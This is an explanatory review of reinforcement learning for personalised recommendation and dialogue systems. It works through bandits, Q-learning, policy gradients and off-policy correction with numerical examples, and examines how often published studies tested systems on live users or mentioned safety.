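# Reinforcement learning for personalised dialogue and recommendation: methods, user traits, safety and the gap between simulated and live evaluation

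## What does it mean to personalise a system with reinforcement learning?

Personalisation means changing what a system does or shows to make it more relevant to a particular person or kind of person. A music service does this when it orders tracks by what a listener has played before, and a tutoring chatbot does it when it explains fractions differently to two pupils. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical score for each result, and learns to favour actions that increase its total score over time. In a personalised system, the score usually comes from the user's response. Den Hengst, Grua and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reinforcement learning for personalization* that learning this way spares designers from specifying in advance how the system should behave. Designers still have to make the difficult choice of which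 responses to count.

Engineers long treated recommendation as a prediction problem, in which the system guesses which item the user will click and then shows it. *Reinforcement Learning based Recommender Systems* (Afsar, Crump and Far, 2021) describes a move towards treating it as a sequence of decisions, where what the system shows now affects what the user does later.

### The loop in a video app and a chatbot

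*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes how Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, uses reinforcement learning. Each time a user asks for more videos, the system starts from a *state*, which consists of the user's age, gender and location, what they did with the videos from their last three requests, and features of the candidate videos. It then takes an *action* by choosing eight numbers that set how much each of eight predictions (watch time, likes, follows and so on) counts in the ranking. The app shows the user the six top-ranked videos, and the user responds by watching, liking, commenting or leaving. The system turns that response into a *reward*, calculated as the seconds watched plus the number of interactions, and adds the response to the user's history, so the next request begins from a new state. When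 the user next opens the app, the system also learns how long they stayed away, which it tries to shorten.

A chatbot fits the same scheme. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) defines the state as the whole conversation so far and the action as a complete reply. The user then writes another message or stops. The reward can stay at zero for many turns until there is an outcome such as a purchase or a solved support problem. A good question in the second turn gets no immediate reward, so the system has to infer afterwards that it helped.

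### States, policies and returns

The usual formal description of this loop is the Markov decision process, which has five parts: the possible states, the possible actions, a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state and action contain everything from the past that is relevant to what comes next. With people, this is doubtful whenever the state leaves much out. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, note that designers can always satisfy the assumption by using the entire history as the state, as Jiang and colleagues do with conversations, although the state may then become too large to handle.

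A policy, written π(a | s), is the rule by which the system chooses: it gives the probability of action a in state s. The discounted return is what the policy tries to make large:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The return is the first reward in full, plus the second multiplied by the discount, plus the third multiplied by the discount twice, and so on to the end. Since nobody knows in advance how a user will respond, training aims for the highest *expected* return, which is the average over the possible outcomes.

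Gazi and colleagues interpret the discount, γ, as the chance that the interaction continues for another step. A learner then looks roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, which is ten steps at 0.9 and twenty at 0.95. Systems define a step differently. In the music feed studied in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026), each step is one track and the discount is 0.9. The reward is 1 for a like plus a tenth of the share of the track that the listener played. Kuaishou's discount of 0.95 applies from one session to the next, so its learner looks about twenty sessions ahead.

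### Looking one step ahead, and further

A contextual bandit is reinforcement learning with a horizon of one step. It picks the action with the highest expected immediate reward, E[r | s, a], given what it knows about the user and the situation, and ignores any effect on later situations. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) applied one to Yahoo's front page. In each round, the algorithm observes a visitor and a pool of articles, chooses an article, receives a reward of 1 for a click or 0 for none, and updates its estimates. Treating visitors as independent of one another is fairly reasonable on a news page, but less so when someone scrolls through forty videos in a row.

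Surveys disagree about whether bandits belong to reinforcement learning. Den Hengst and colleagues include them as a special case, while Afsar and colleagues leave them out of their survey of 97 papers. Here, "sequential learner" means a system that, unlike a bandit, accounts for the later effects of its actions.

A bandit and a sequential learner can choose differently in the same situation. Suppose a video app can open a session with a sensational clip, which earns a reward of 1 and after which the user leaves, or show modest clips, which earn 0.6 each and of which the user watches three. A bandit compares the immediate rewards, 1 and 0.6, and shows the sensational clip. A sequential learner compares discounted returns. With a discount factor of 0.9, the sensational clip is worth 1, because nothing follows it, and the modest clips are worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.81 × 0.6, or about 1.63, so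 the sequential learner shows the modest clips.

The answer depends on the discount factor. Below about 0.46, later clips count for so little that the sequential learner also picks the sensational one. Both learners are trained to maximise the same reward. If that reward is watch time, the sequential learner maximises it over a longer period, which may or may not be better for the user.

*Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues, 2019) models a richer version of the same dilemma. "Chocolate" items engage the user now but reduce engagement over time, and "Kale" items do the reverse. The items affect later engagement through the user's satisfaction, which changes slowly and which the system cannot observe. Kale is the better choice when satisfaction is low, and Chocolate is better once satisfaction is high enough, but their long-run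 values are close. With noise added to the satisfaction level, a standard learning algorithm run ten times gave practically indistinguishable estimates for Chocolate and Kale at all but the highest satisfaction levels.

The model is a deliberate simplification, but there is some evidence for the slow change it assumes. Mladenov and colleagues cite earlier work in which the quality and number of ads changed people's readiness to click over months. They estimate that a policy can influence such hidden states over tens of thousands of steps. With a discount of 0.9, a reward a hundred steps away counts for less than 0.003% of its full value, so even a sequential learner with that discount would miss an effect this slow.

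Chatbot training has gone through a similar change. According to the survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), early successes came from optimising single replies, and newer work optimises whole conversations. Jiang and colleagues remark that training on single replies, with each complete reply as one action, is close to a bandit problem. The difference matters most when the benefit of a turn comes later. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025) describes a chatbot that receives extra reward for improving its model of the user during the conversation, so that it can adapt its later advice. Language models simulated the users in the experiments.

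### What counts as feedback

Explicit feedback is a judgement that the user gives on purpose, such as a star rating or a thumbs-up. Implicit feedback is behaviour from which the system infers a judgement, such as whether the user watches a recommended video or continues a conversation. Papers do not use the labels consistently. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls heart reactions to the messages of Meta's chatbot implicit, but they are explicit by the definition above, because a user has to press and hold a message and then choose the heart.

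Explicit feedback is easy to interpret but scarce. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart. Han and colleagues labelled every other message in their training data 0, which lumps together replies people disliked, replies they liked without saying so, and replies they barely read. Asking for more ratings would interrupt people, so Liu, Zhang and Choi (*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, 2025) looked for implicit feedback in chat logs, such as a follow-up message showing that the user wanted clarification. Training on the content of that feedback improved a model's answers to short questions written by people, but not to longer, more complex ones.

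Implicit feedback is plentiful, but one behaviour can have several causes. A long conversation may mean that the user is enjoying it or that the chatbot still has not answered their question. Return visits are also hard to interpret. Cai and colleagues found that they vary with events outside the app and between weekdays and weekends, and that very active users come back soon whatever the system shows them.

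### Exploration and the importance weight

A system gets responses only to the items it has shown. If the app in the example has always opened with sensational clips, it has no record of anyone staying for three modest ones, and its estimates for modest clips are guesses. Exploration means trying actions that do not currently look best to learn their value. The simplest method is to show a random item a small fraction of the time. Some users get a worse item as a result, and they may not be around to benefit from what the system learns. Random picks also become wasteful in a large catalogue. Pinterest has hundreds of millions of items to recommend, and *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) found plain random exploration inefficient there because so few items earn any reward.

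Designers can also try to learn about a new policy from data that an older one collected. The basic tool is the importance weight:

w = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

An action's weight is the new policy's probability of choosing it divided by the old policy's probability. Suppose the old policy opened with a modest clip 10% of the time and a sensational one otherwise, while the new policy would open with a modest clip 80% of the time. Each modest opening in the log then gets a weight of 0.8/0.1 = 8, and each sensational opening gets 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. If the first reward averages 0.6 for modest openings and 1 for sensational ones, then in a log of 100 openings the 10 modest ones contribute 10 × 8 × 0.6 = 48 and the 90 sensational ones contribute 90 × 0.22 × 1, or about 20. The total of 68 gives an average of 0.68 per opening, which matches the expected first reward under the new policy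 (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1).

For a sequence of actions, the weights multiply. If the same probabilities hold at every step, three modest clips in a row have a weight of 8 × 8 × 8 = 512, and the old policy produced such a run in only one session out of a thousand. A single unusual user can therefore change the estimate substantially. Matveev and colleagues describe this variance as severe. They add that the old policy must have given some probability to everything the new policy might do, and that the old policy's probabilities must be known. In practice, engineers often have to estimate these probabilities, which introduces more error.

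### Simulators, logs and live users

A designer can train or test a policy in three places, and they differ in who or what supplies the response.

In a simulator, a program takes the user's place. Ben Ayed and colleagues at Pinterest used the model that already predicted users' reactions to videos, so that the new policy could explore without degrading anyone's experience. The reward in this simulator is a weighted sum of the old model's predictions, so the new policy also learns from that model's errors. The team reasonably regards the resulting closeness to existing behaviour as a safeguard, but it also limits what the simulator can reveal. In *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024) add that developers often build simulators to predict short-term effects and rarely connect them to the rest of the live product, which also shapes what a user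 sees.

Logged data are inexpensive to use and expose nobody to anything new, but they cover only what earlier policies showed, and a new policy can change how people behave. Reports of results from logs also tend to omit that the results came from logs. Li and colleagues' news recommender is well known for a 12.5% gain in clicks over a bandit that ignored context. That gain was measured offline, by replaying recorded traffic in which visitors had seen randomly chosen articles, but den Hengst and colleagues describe it as an increase for an existing online news engine.

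A/B tests measure how live users really respond. Hsu and colleagues call well-designed ones the gold standard but list three drawbacks: it takes time for a difference to become statistically clear, people who get a poor version have a worse experience, and some of them leave. They studied the screen where new YouTube Music users pick artists they like. Each person goes through it only once, so a better version can't later make up for a bad one. These problems are worse when outcomes are slow to appear. At Kuaishou, Cai and colleagues needed about 100 days before the difference in how often people opened the app levelled off.

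Most companies that learn from live users do so in rounds. They deploy a policy, collect a batch of interactions over days or weeks, retrain, and deploy again. Jiang and colleagues call this "batch online". The rounds can be much shorter. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, can use user responses to produce a new version of its model every five hours.

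Systems can be trained in one setting and tested in another, and readers can easily mistake a description of one for a description of the other. Ben Ayed and colleagues trained in a simulator and then ran a live test. Matveev and colleagues trained on logs and evaluated the result with logs and a learned model of listeners' feedback. Jiang and colleagues designed their method for batches of real conversations, but their experiments consist of six negotiation tasks against another language model.

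### Why people are harder to simulate than games

Much of reinforcement learning's reputation comes from games and robotics, where good simulators exist. Gazi and colleagues give the example of an agent that beat champion human players at the racing game Gran Turismo. Its developers trained it entirely in simulation, then deployed it as a fixed controller. It could crash any number of times, and the track and physics stayed the same between races.

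No simulator copies a person exactly. Even in programming, where a simulated environment can be very faithful, Jackson and colleagues write that "it's much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it". People's satisfaction and tastes can't be observed directly, and they change, partly because of what the system does. Outside events also affect how people respond. A game returns its reward at once, whereas the return visits that Kuaishou wants take hours or days. People also differ from one another, so data from last year's users may fit this year's badly. The system can't fill the gaps in its data by experimenting freely on people, because the experiments may harm them, burden them or make them leave.

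A simulator fitted to records of real behaviour is limited by what those records cover. Its purpose is to predict how users would respond to a new policy, but it may do this badly if the records show their responses to only one other policy. Hsu and colleagues therefore collected data under several policies before building their simulated users, which required trying those policies on real people first.

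## How often do published studies consider user responses, safety and live users?

People are hard to simulate, so it matters how often researchers test these systems on live users. A 2020 review of 166 studies by Den Hengst and colleagues found that about a third included a test with live users, 30 mentioned safety as a concern, and only six did both.

### What the reviewers recorded

The review's search, run on 6 June 2018, covered five databases (Scopus, IEEE Xplore, the ACM Digital Library, DBLP and Google Scholar) and looked for "reinforcement learning" or "contextual bandit" together with "personalised", "customised", "tailored" or a similar word. The search terms did not include "recommend", so the review probably misses recommender papers that don't also use a word like "personalised".

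The reviewers describe each study's setting by seven aspects:

- whether users state what suits them or the system infers it
- whether safety is a concern
- whether a model of user responses exists beforehand
- whether data on user responses exist beforehand
- how easily the system can collect new interactions
- whether privacy is a concern
- whether the system can measure everything it needs in order to personalise

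They turned these aspects into eight yes-or-no questions, then added seven questions about the algorithm and its training and five about evaluation, for a total of twenty. Two people used each paper's summary to check whether it was eligible, but a single reviewer then read the full text and answered the questions. The team published the data as *Release of the systematic literature review into Reinforcement Learning for personalization* (2020) and also printed every study's codes in an appendix. Some of the figures below come from a recount of these codes.

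### Responses, traits and algorithms

Data on how users respond to the system were available beforehand in 66 studies, and a model of their responses was available in 41. According to the appendix, 53 studies had only data, 28 had only a model, 13 had both and 72 had neither. (The article's text lists 53, 41, 12 and 71, which add up to 177. The 41 is evidently the total for all studies with a model.) About half of the studies with neither used a simulator for training or evaluation. Their designers had no data or existing model to build on, so they presumably based the simulated users on their own assumptions about how people behave.

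The hundred studies outside the 66 may still have used users' responses, since a system can start with none and collect them as it runs. The coding also looks strict. Of the 59 studies that evaluated a system on existing data, 29 have a "no" for the availability of response data. The question concerns responses to the system's own behaviour, so hospital records of what doctors did might not qualify, and one of the 29 is about weaning intensive-care patients off ventilators. But that explanation works less well for the web recommenders and marketing systems among the 29. The reviewers had expected the share of studies with response data to rise as more of life moved online, but found no clear trend.

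Most systems inferred whether their behaviour suited the user (130 studies), while 39 had users say so explicitly. Some did both.

User traits played no part in 73 studies, which is odd for a literature on personalisation. This is partly because a system can adapt to people without using their traits. Of the 73 studies, 22 trained a separate learner for each person, and three trained one for each group. In the other 48, one learner served everyone. Such a learner can still react to what someone has just done, but it treats two people who have just done the same thing identically.

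Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation, appears in 60 studies. The great majority of algorithm names occur only once, and just 20 occur more often. Some of this variety arises because the reviewers kept the name each paper used, and so counted "deep reinforcement learning" separately from particular deep algorithms. They also suggest that leading journals and conferences may reward novelty, which would encourage researchers to present small variations as new methods. If an algorithm appears in only one study, the review has no second result to check the first against.

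### What "realistic evaluation" includes

The review's headline figures are 104 studies with a realistic evaluation and 63 without. These add up to 167, one more than the number of studies reviewed. The appendix gives 62 for the second group, and the reviewers' percentages also fit 62.

A larger problem is what "realistic" covers. Den Hengst and colleagues count a study as realistic if it tested the system on live users or on existing records of user behaviour, and the two provide very different evidence, since logs show responses only to earlier systems. The appendix allows the two to be separated:

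- 45 studies had a live test and no test on existing data
- 50 had a test on existing data and no live test
- 9 had both

Live users took part in 54 of the 166 studies (33%), although 63% were counted as having a "realistic" evaluation. Simulation was the most common kind of test, used in 78 studies, some of which also ran another kind. Of the 62 studies without a realistic evaluation, about 50 used only a simulator, and the other dozen or so used none of the three kinds of test.

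Researchers can learn little about personalisation from a live test without a comparison. In 59 studies they compared their system with one that did not personalise, and in 46 they compared it with a method other than reinforcement learning. Only 24 or 25 studies, about 15% of the literature reviewed, had both a live test and a comparison with a non-personalised system. The exact number is uncertain because two studies share a reference number in the appendix. It is also an upper limit on how many studies showed whether personalising helped real users, because the codes do not record whether the comparison was made in the live test or in a simulator.

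The number of realistic evaluations has risen, and the review's abstract describes them as having "become more prevalent", but their share of all studies has not risen. Den Hengst and colleagues call that worrying, along with the flat share of studies that compare different approaches. Up to 2007 there were few studies, and most had a realistic evaluation.

None of the twenty items covers how many people took part in a live test or how long it lasted. A live test can be very small. The review counts DJ-MC, a playlist recommender, as tested live. Afsar and colleagues, whose survey of recommenders overlaps with the review, report that it had 47 participants.

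The overlap between the surveys also allows a check on the coding, and the two teams sometimes classify the same paper differently. Afsar and colleagues list the news recommender DRN as tested both on logs and online, while den Hengst and colleagues record only the live test. The surveys also seem to disagree about Preda and Popescu's 2005 web recommender, which one lists as an online study with 500 users and the other as a test on existing data. The review's introduction treats the Yahoo news experiment as live, but the appendix correctly lists it as a test on existing data. Two or three discrepancies still leave the count of 54 roughly right, but it is safer to read it as "about a third" than as an exact figure.

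### Recommendation, commerce and dialogue

The 166 studies range from insulin dosing to office lighting, and health is the largest domain. Totals for the whole review are therefore weak evidence about recommenders or chatbots. The following breakdown sorts the codes by domain.

| Domain | Studies | Response data beforehand | Test on existing data | Live test | Safety mentioned | Privacy mentioned |
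|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 44 | 13 | 17 | 8 | 18 | 2 |
| Entertainment | 30 | 17–18 | 10 | 14–15 | 0 | 5 |
| Commerce | 28 | 13 | 16 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Education | 25 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Communication | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| All others | 35 | 11–12 | 6 | 11–12 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 166 | 66 | 59 | 54 | 30 | 9 |

About half of the entertainment studies had a live test, compared with fewer than a fifth of the health studies. None of the entertainment studies mentioned safety, while 41% of the health studies did. One bad song recommendation hurts nobody, which probably explains why safety did not come up in entertainment. That reasoning is weaker for the effects of using a recommender for months, which a researcher who thinks only about single recommendations may never consider. Entertainment studies did mention privacy, and they account for five of the nine studies that did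 so.

Two commerce studies mention safety. One, by Mahmood, Mujtaba and Venturini, describes a conversational recommender. The other, by Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh, is about choosing advertisements to increase a customer's lifetime value "with guarantees", so the method apparently protects the advertiser's return.

The domain labels can be misleading. Of the four studies under "Communication", three are about phone and wireless services rather than chatbots, and the fourth, the only one to mention safety, is about diabetes. "Entertainment" includes some work on mobile-network handovers, and one paper on choosing university courses is classified under health.

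The reviewers did not give dialogue its own category. Judging by their titles, ten of the 166 studies are about dialogue or conversational recommendation, and the reviewers filed them under commerce, education and "domain independent". Five of the ten had a live test. One, the conversational recommender by Mahmood and colleagues, mentioned safety. Another live-tested study, by Hiraoka and colleagues, did not mention safety even though its dialogue system learned how to persuade people, which would be an obvious subject for a safety discussion today.

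Ten studies are too few to support percentages, and the review's search took place more than four years before ChatGPT appeared. Most of the dialogue systems in the review were built for narrow purposes such as pronunciation practice or shopping, so it can't show how researchers now evaluate general-purpose assistants.

### Why do studies with live users mention safety less?

Den Hengst and colleagues found that 25.8% of the studies without a realistic evaluation mentioned safety, against 13.5% of those with one. Safety comes up in 16 of the 62 studies with neither a live test nor a test on existing data (26%), in 8 of the 50 tested only on existing data (16%), and in 6 of the 54 tested live (11%). Safety arguably deserves the most attention in live tests, because they expose real people to the system.

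The most plausible explanation is that researchers avoid testing systems on people when mistakes could be dangerous. Four of the 16 studies in the first group are about controlling blood sugar in diabetes. Others concern anaesthesia, drug doses for anaemia, oxygen levels and a car's cruise control. Letting an untrained learner experiment on live patients or drivers would be unsafe, so the researchers used simulators and had an obvious reason to write about safety. If so, the figures reflect sensible caution and don't show that people who run live tests are careless.

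Health research alone doesn't explain this gap, which remains when health studies are excluded. Outside health, 7 of 43 studies without a realistic evaluation mention safety (16%), compared with 5 of 79 with one (6%). Within health, the figures are 9 of 19 and 9 of 25. Health papers are somewhat more common in the group without a realistic evaluation, but if that group had the same share of health papers as the other, about 24% of its studies would still mention safety, instead of 26%. Danger also varies within domains. Cruise control, for example, is outside health but is still a poor candidate for trial and error on the road.

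How researchers write up their work may also contribute. Researchers who have only a simulator need to justify using it, and safety is an acceptable reason. Those who ran a live study may have dealt with safety in an ethics application and left it out of the paper, or may have picked a harmless problem to begin with. Ease of collecting data does not seem to explain which studies included a realistic evaluation. The reviewers were surprised to find that they had judged new interactions easy to collect in 58% of the studies with a realistic evaluation and 60% of those without.

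The gap could also be partly luck. If mentioning safety were unrelated to how a study evaluated its system, a difference as large as 25.8% against 13.5% would still appear in roughly one in twenty collections of 166 studies. The difference between live-tested studies and all the rest (11% against 21%) is weaker evidence, because one that large would appear about one time in ten. The first gap would also have shrunk by more than half if a second reader had marked four of the 16 papers "no".

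The safety item is "Safety is mentioned as a concern in the article", so a single sentence is enough for a "yes", and a study that carefully measured harm under another name could get a "no". Den Hengst and colleagues deliberately kept the item vague to help researchers find work in similar settings, and they acknowledge that any use of reinforcement learning raises safety concerns at some level. They did not code whether a study measured harm, limited what the system could try, or had a rule for stopping the test. The count of 30 studies is therefore an upper bound on how many named safety as a concern, and a poor guide to how many did anything about it.

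Little of the evidence from the six studies that combined a live test with a mention of safety bears on recommendation and dialogue. Four are health studies of a service robot, an assistant for people who need support at home, a robotic camera and a prosthesis. One presents a method for testing crowd workers. The sixth, the conversational recommender, is the only one that makes recommendations.

### Recommenders up to 2021

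Afsar and colleagues conducted a later, narrower review. They searched Google Scholar for "reinforcement learning recommender system", went through the first 1,000 of about 33,000 results, checked other libraries, and selected 97 papers published up to September 2021.

They report that among the recommenders that use deep learning, more than half worked with existing data, almost 40% with a simulator and 10% with live users. These are percentages of all the settings used, and some systems used two. In their table, 9 of the 73 systems (12%) involved live users. This category covers training as well as testing, so fewer systems may have had a proper live evaluation.

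This is well below the third in den Hengst and colleagues' data, and further below the 40% or so in their entertainment and commerce studies. The two reviews' figures are not directly comparable. Only the earlier review includes bandits, which are simpler to deploy, and it counts any test with people, including small laboratory sessions. But Afsar and colleagues also find a fall within their own sample, where live studies make up about a quarter of the work on older recommenders and a share almost 60% smaller for deep-learning ones. They infer that live studies have become more difficult or costly.

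The absolute numbers can be interpreted less pessimistically. The older recommenders account for six live studies and the deep-learning ones for nine, all from 2018 to 2021. The number of live studies did not fall, but papers that needed no users multiplied. Such papers are easy to write when anyone can download a dataset, and 21 of the 73 deep-learning systems used MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. In den Hengst and colleagues' sample, the number of realistic evaluations also grew, but their share did not.

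Five of the six early live studies were also small, with 5, 13, 47, 469 and 500 users. The sixth ran for two years in an online bookshop and reached 5,000 to 6,000 different users a day.

Afsar and colleagues also list the measures reported for each deep-learning system, most of which are measures of ranking accuracy or reward. Only one of the 73 entries includes a measure called risk. Singh and colleagues designed that recommender to subtract a penalty for health risk from its reward, and tested it in a simulator with MovieLens data. The entries for two hospital systems include mortality, which their designers estimated from patient records. The measures for the nine systems that involved live users include click-through rates, viewing time, accuracy and energy savings, but none measures harm.

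## Which learning algorithms are used, and how do they work?

Den Hengst and colleagues found many algorithm names, but most of the algorithms belong to a few families. Q-learning estimates the long-run value of each action, while a contextual bandit estimates only its immediate reward. Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly, and actor-critic methods use value estimates to guide these adjustments. Recommender papers from 2025 and 2026 use several of these families, while chatbot training relies mostly on policy gradients.

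### Q-learning

The input to Q-learning is a record of single steps, each made up of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. For each state and action, the algorithm keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted return from taking that action and then choosing the best-looking action every time afterwards. After each step it updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

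The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state, and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves towards the target. Suppose the current estimate is 0.5, the learning rate is 0.1, the reward is 1, the discount is 0.9 and the best action in the next state has a value of 2. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, which is 2.3 above the current estimate. The estimate moves a tenth of that distance, to 0.73. If the same step happened again, it would rise to 0.94, and with enough repeats it would approach 2.8.

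The next-state term lets Q-learning account for later rewards. In the earlier video app example, the target for an opening modest clip is at first only that clip's own reward, 0.6. As the estimates for the second and third clips rise, the target rises too, until it reaches 1.63.

Q-learning can learn from actions that another system chose, without importance weights, because its update uses the highest estimated value among the next actions, whatever the other system did next. But the highest estimate tends to be too high. If three items are each worth 1 and their estimates are 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3, the update uses 1.3. Double Q-learning reduces this error by choosing the action with one set of estimates and valuing it with another.

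The method suits problems with few actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes how Facebook used it to decide whether to send or drop a notification. Facebook's platform first checks whether a problem needs a sequential learner. If nothing in the current state helps to predict the next state, ordinary prediction is enough. If no feature of the state both responds to the action and predicts reward, a bandit is enough.

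### Deep Q-networks and huge catalogues

No table can hold a separate value for every possible user history. A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the squared gap between target and estimate:

L(θ) = E[(r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ) − Q(s, a; θ))²]

The target depends on the network being trained, so it changes as the network learns. To steady it, engineers usually compute the target with an older copy of the network, and they train on random samples of stored steps.

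The standard network takes in the state and has one output per action. This works for a choice between "send" and "drop" but not for 100 million videos. As Ben Ayed and colleagues point out, such a network receives no information about the videos, so it can't apply what it learns about one video to a similar one. Their network at Pinterest takes in the features of the user's state and of one video, and outputs a single value. It has to run once for every video it scores, so Pinterest limits the computation by scoring only the candidates that an earlier retrieval stage selects.

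The team also needed several aids to get the network to learn. They tested these in a simulator with 100 users and 100,000 videos:

- **Starting point.** A network that began with the production model's weights was better at the outset than a randomly initialised one was after 500,000 training iterations.
- **Reward.** The predicted probability of a save worked as a reward. A reward of 1 or 0 produced no gain after 500,000 samples.
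- **Exploration.** The learner took the best-looking video 80% of the time and otherwise drew from the top quarter, favouring higher values. Fully random exploration improved quickly and then stalled.

The first and third of these aids, like the simulator, keep the learner's recommendations close to those Pinterest already makes. The discount factor is 0.75, which gives this learner an effective horizon of only about four videos.

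### Contextual bandits: LinUCB and Thompson sampling

A contextual bandit needs only the context, the action and the immediate reward. LinUCB, the algorithm that Li and colleagues tested on Yahoo's news traffic, describes each pairing of a visitor and an article by a list of numbers x. It assumes that the expected reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, with separate weights for each article. Its score for an article is:

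score = x·θ̂ + c √(xᵀA⁻¹x), where θ̂ = A⁻¹b

The first term is the estimated reward and the second is a bonus for uncertainty. The matrix A summarises the visitors who have seen the article, and the vector b adds up the features of those who clicked. LinUCB shows the article with the highest score, then adds xxᵀ to that article's A and rx to its b. For a new article, A starts as the identity matrix and b as a vector of zeros.

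In the simplest case x is always 1, so A is one plus the number of times the article has appeared, and b is its number of clicks. An article with 10 clicks from 99 appearances has an estimate of 10/100 = 0.10 and a bonus of c × √(1/100), or 0.1c. An article with no clicks from three appearances has an estimate of 0 and a bonus of 0.5c. If c is 1, the newer article scores higher, with 0.50 against 0.20. If c is 0.2, the older one scores higher, with 0.12 against 0.10. Li and colleagues derive a value for c from the desired level of confidence (about 2.4 for 95%), but note that this value may be larger than necessary and that tuning c may get more clicks.

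Thompson sampling explores by using randomness instead of LinUCB's bonus. It keeps a probability distribution over each article's weights, draws one set of weights from each distribution, and shows the article that scores highest with the drawn weights. After the visitor responds, it updates that article's distribution. Li and colleagues note that LinUCB's estimate can also be interpreted as a distribution, a bell curve centred on θ̂ with a spread given by A⁻¹. In the example, Thompson sampling would draw the older article's value from a curve centred on 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the newer one's from a curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The newer article would win about 42% of the time.

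Thompson sampling's randomness gives every article some chance of being chosen, so its logs can be used with importance weights to evaluate a policy that would have chosen differently. LinUCB's logs can't be used this way because it always picks the top-scoring article.

Bandits are useful where new items keep arriving, as on a news page. They typically fail by choosing sensational clips. LinUCB also has trouble when tastes change. Its uncertainty only shrinks as data accumulate, so it may stop showing an article that has become more appealing since it last appeared.

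### Policy gradients and actor-critic methods

A policy-gradient method skips the table of values and adjusts the policy itself. Its input is whole sequences of states, actions and rewards. The basic version, REINFORCE, changes the policy's parameters in this direction:

∇J = E[Σ Rₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

Here Rₜ is the discounted return from step t onwards, and ∇ log π is the change in parameters that most increases the probability of the action taken. Actions followed by high returns therefore become more likely.

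Suppose the video app's policy opens with a modest clip half the time, and each opening has a score that determines its probability. After a modest opening with a return of 1.63, an update with a step size of 0.1 raises that opening's score by 0.1 × 1.63 × 0.5, or about 0.08, and lowers the other score by the same amount. The probability of a modest opening rises to 54%. A sensational opening with a return of 1 would also become more likely, but by less. The policy therefore comes to favour modest clips only on average, over many sessions, some of which raise the probability of a sensational opening.

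This noise is the main weakness of the method. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average return, reduces it. An actor-critic method learns the baseline: the actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the value V(s) of each state. After each step the method computes an advantage:

A = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The update then uses A in place of the return. In the example, the opening state is worth 1.31, the average of 1.63 and 1. After one modest clip the rest of the session is worth 1.14, so the advantage of a modest opening is 0.6 + 0.9 × 1.14 − 1.31, or about 0.31. For a sensational opening it is 1 + 0 − 1.31 = −0.31. Each time the policy tries the sensational clip, the update now makes that choice less likely, and the learner doesn't have to wait for the session to end.

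Reducing noise can greatly improve results. Rawat simulated a producer learning how much to supply to a market, and measured how much profit each learner lost compared with the best policy. REINFORCE lost about 657 units with a simple running average as its baseline, but only about 38 with a baseline fitted to the state and simulations run in matched pairs. The drawback of a critic is that the actor inherits its mistakes. If the critic overvalues a state, the actor learns to steer users towards it.

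### Recommending several items at once

The policy in these formulas chooses one item, but most recommenders show several. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) addresses this for YouTube, where the policy chooses among millions of videos and learns from logs.

Suppose the system draws K videos independently from the policy and removes duplicates. The probability that a given video appears at least once is 1 − (1 − π)ᴷ, where π is short for π(a | s). Maximising the reward from this set, instead of from a single pick, adds one factor to the gradient:

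∇J ≈ E[w × K(1 − π)ᴷ⁻¹ × R × ∇ log π]

The expectation is over logged choices, R is the return that followed, and the importance weight w corrects for the old system having shown some videos far more than others. The factor K(1 − π)ᴷ⁻¹ depends on how likely the video already is to appear. The following values are for K = 16, which YouTube used in production.

| Policy's probability of the video | Chance that it appears in the set | Extra factor |
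|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 15.8 |
| 10% | 81% | 3.3 |
| 50% | over 99.99% | 0.0005 |

Training strongly increases the probability of a promising video that is unlikely to appear, but hardly increases it for one that is almost certain to appear, which leaves probability for other videos.

Chen and colleagues tested both corrections in small simulations, which Rawat describes. In one, ten items had rewards of 1 to 10 and the old policy mostly showed the worst. The learner found the best item with the importance weight but settled on middling items without it. In the other, two items had rewards of 10 and 9 and the rest had 1. The ordinary method put nearly all its probability on the best item, whereas a version for K = 2 split it roughly 60 to 40 between the top two.

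The formula assumes that at most one item in the set earns a reward and that an item's value doesn't depend on the items shown with it, so it doesn't account for two near-identical videos competing for the same click. YouTube also kept only one importance weight per choice and capped it at about 20. This prevents the huge products that come from multiplying weights over long sequences, but it biases the result, because the weight doesn't correct for later choices or for how often the new policy would reach the same state. In *Supervised Advantage Actor-Critic for Recommender Systems* (2021), an importance weight improved a corrected ranking score for clicks but not for purchases, which were too few to give stable weights.

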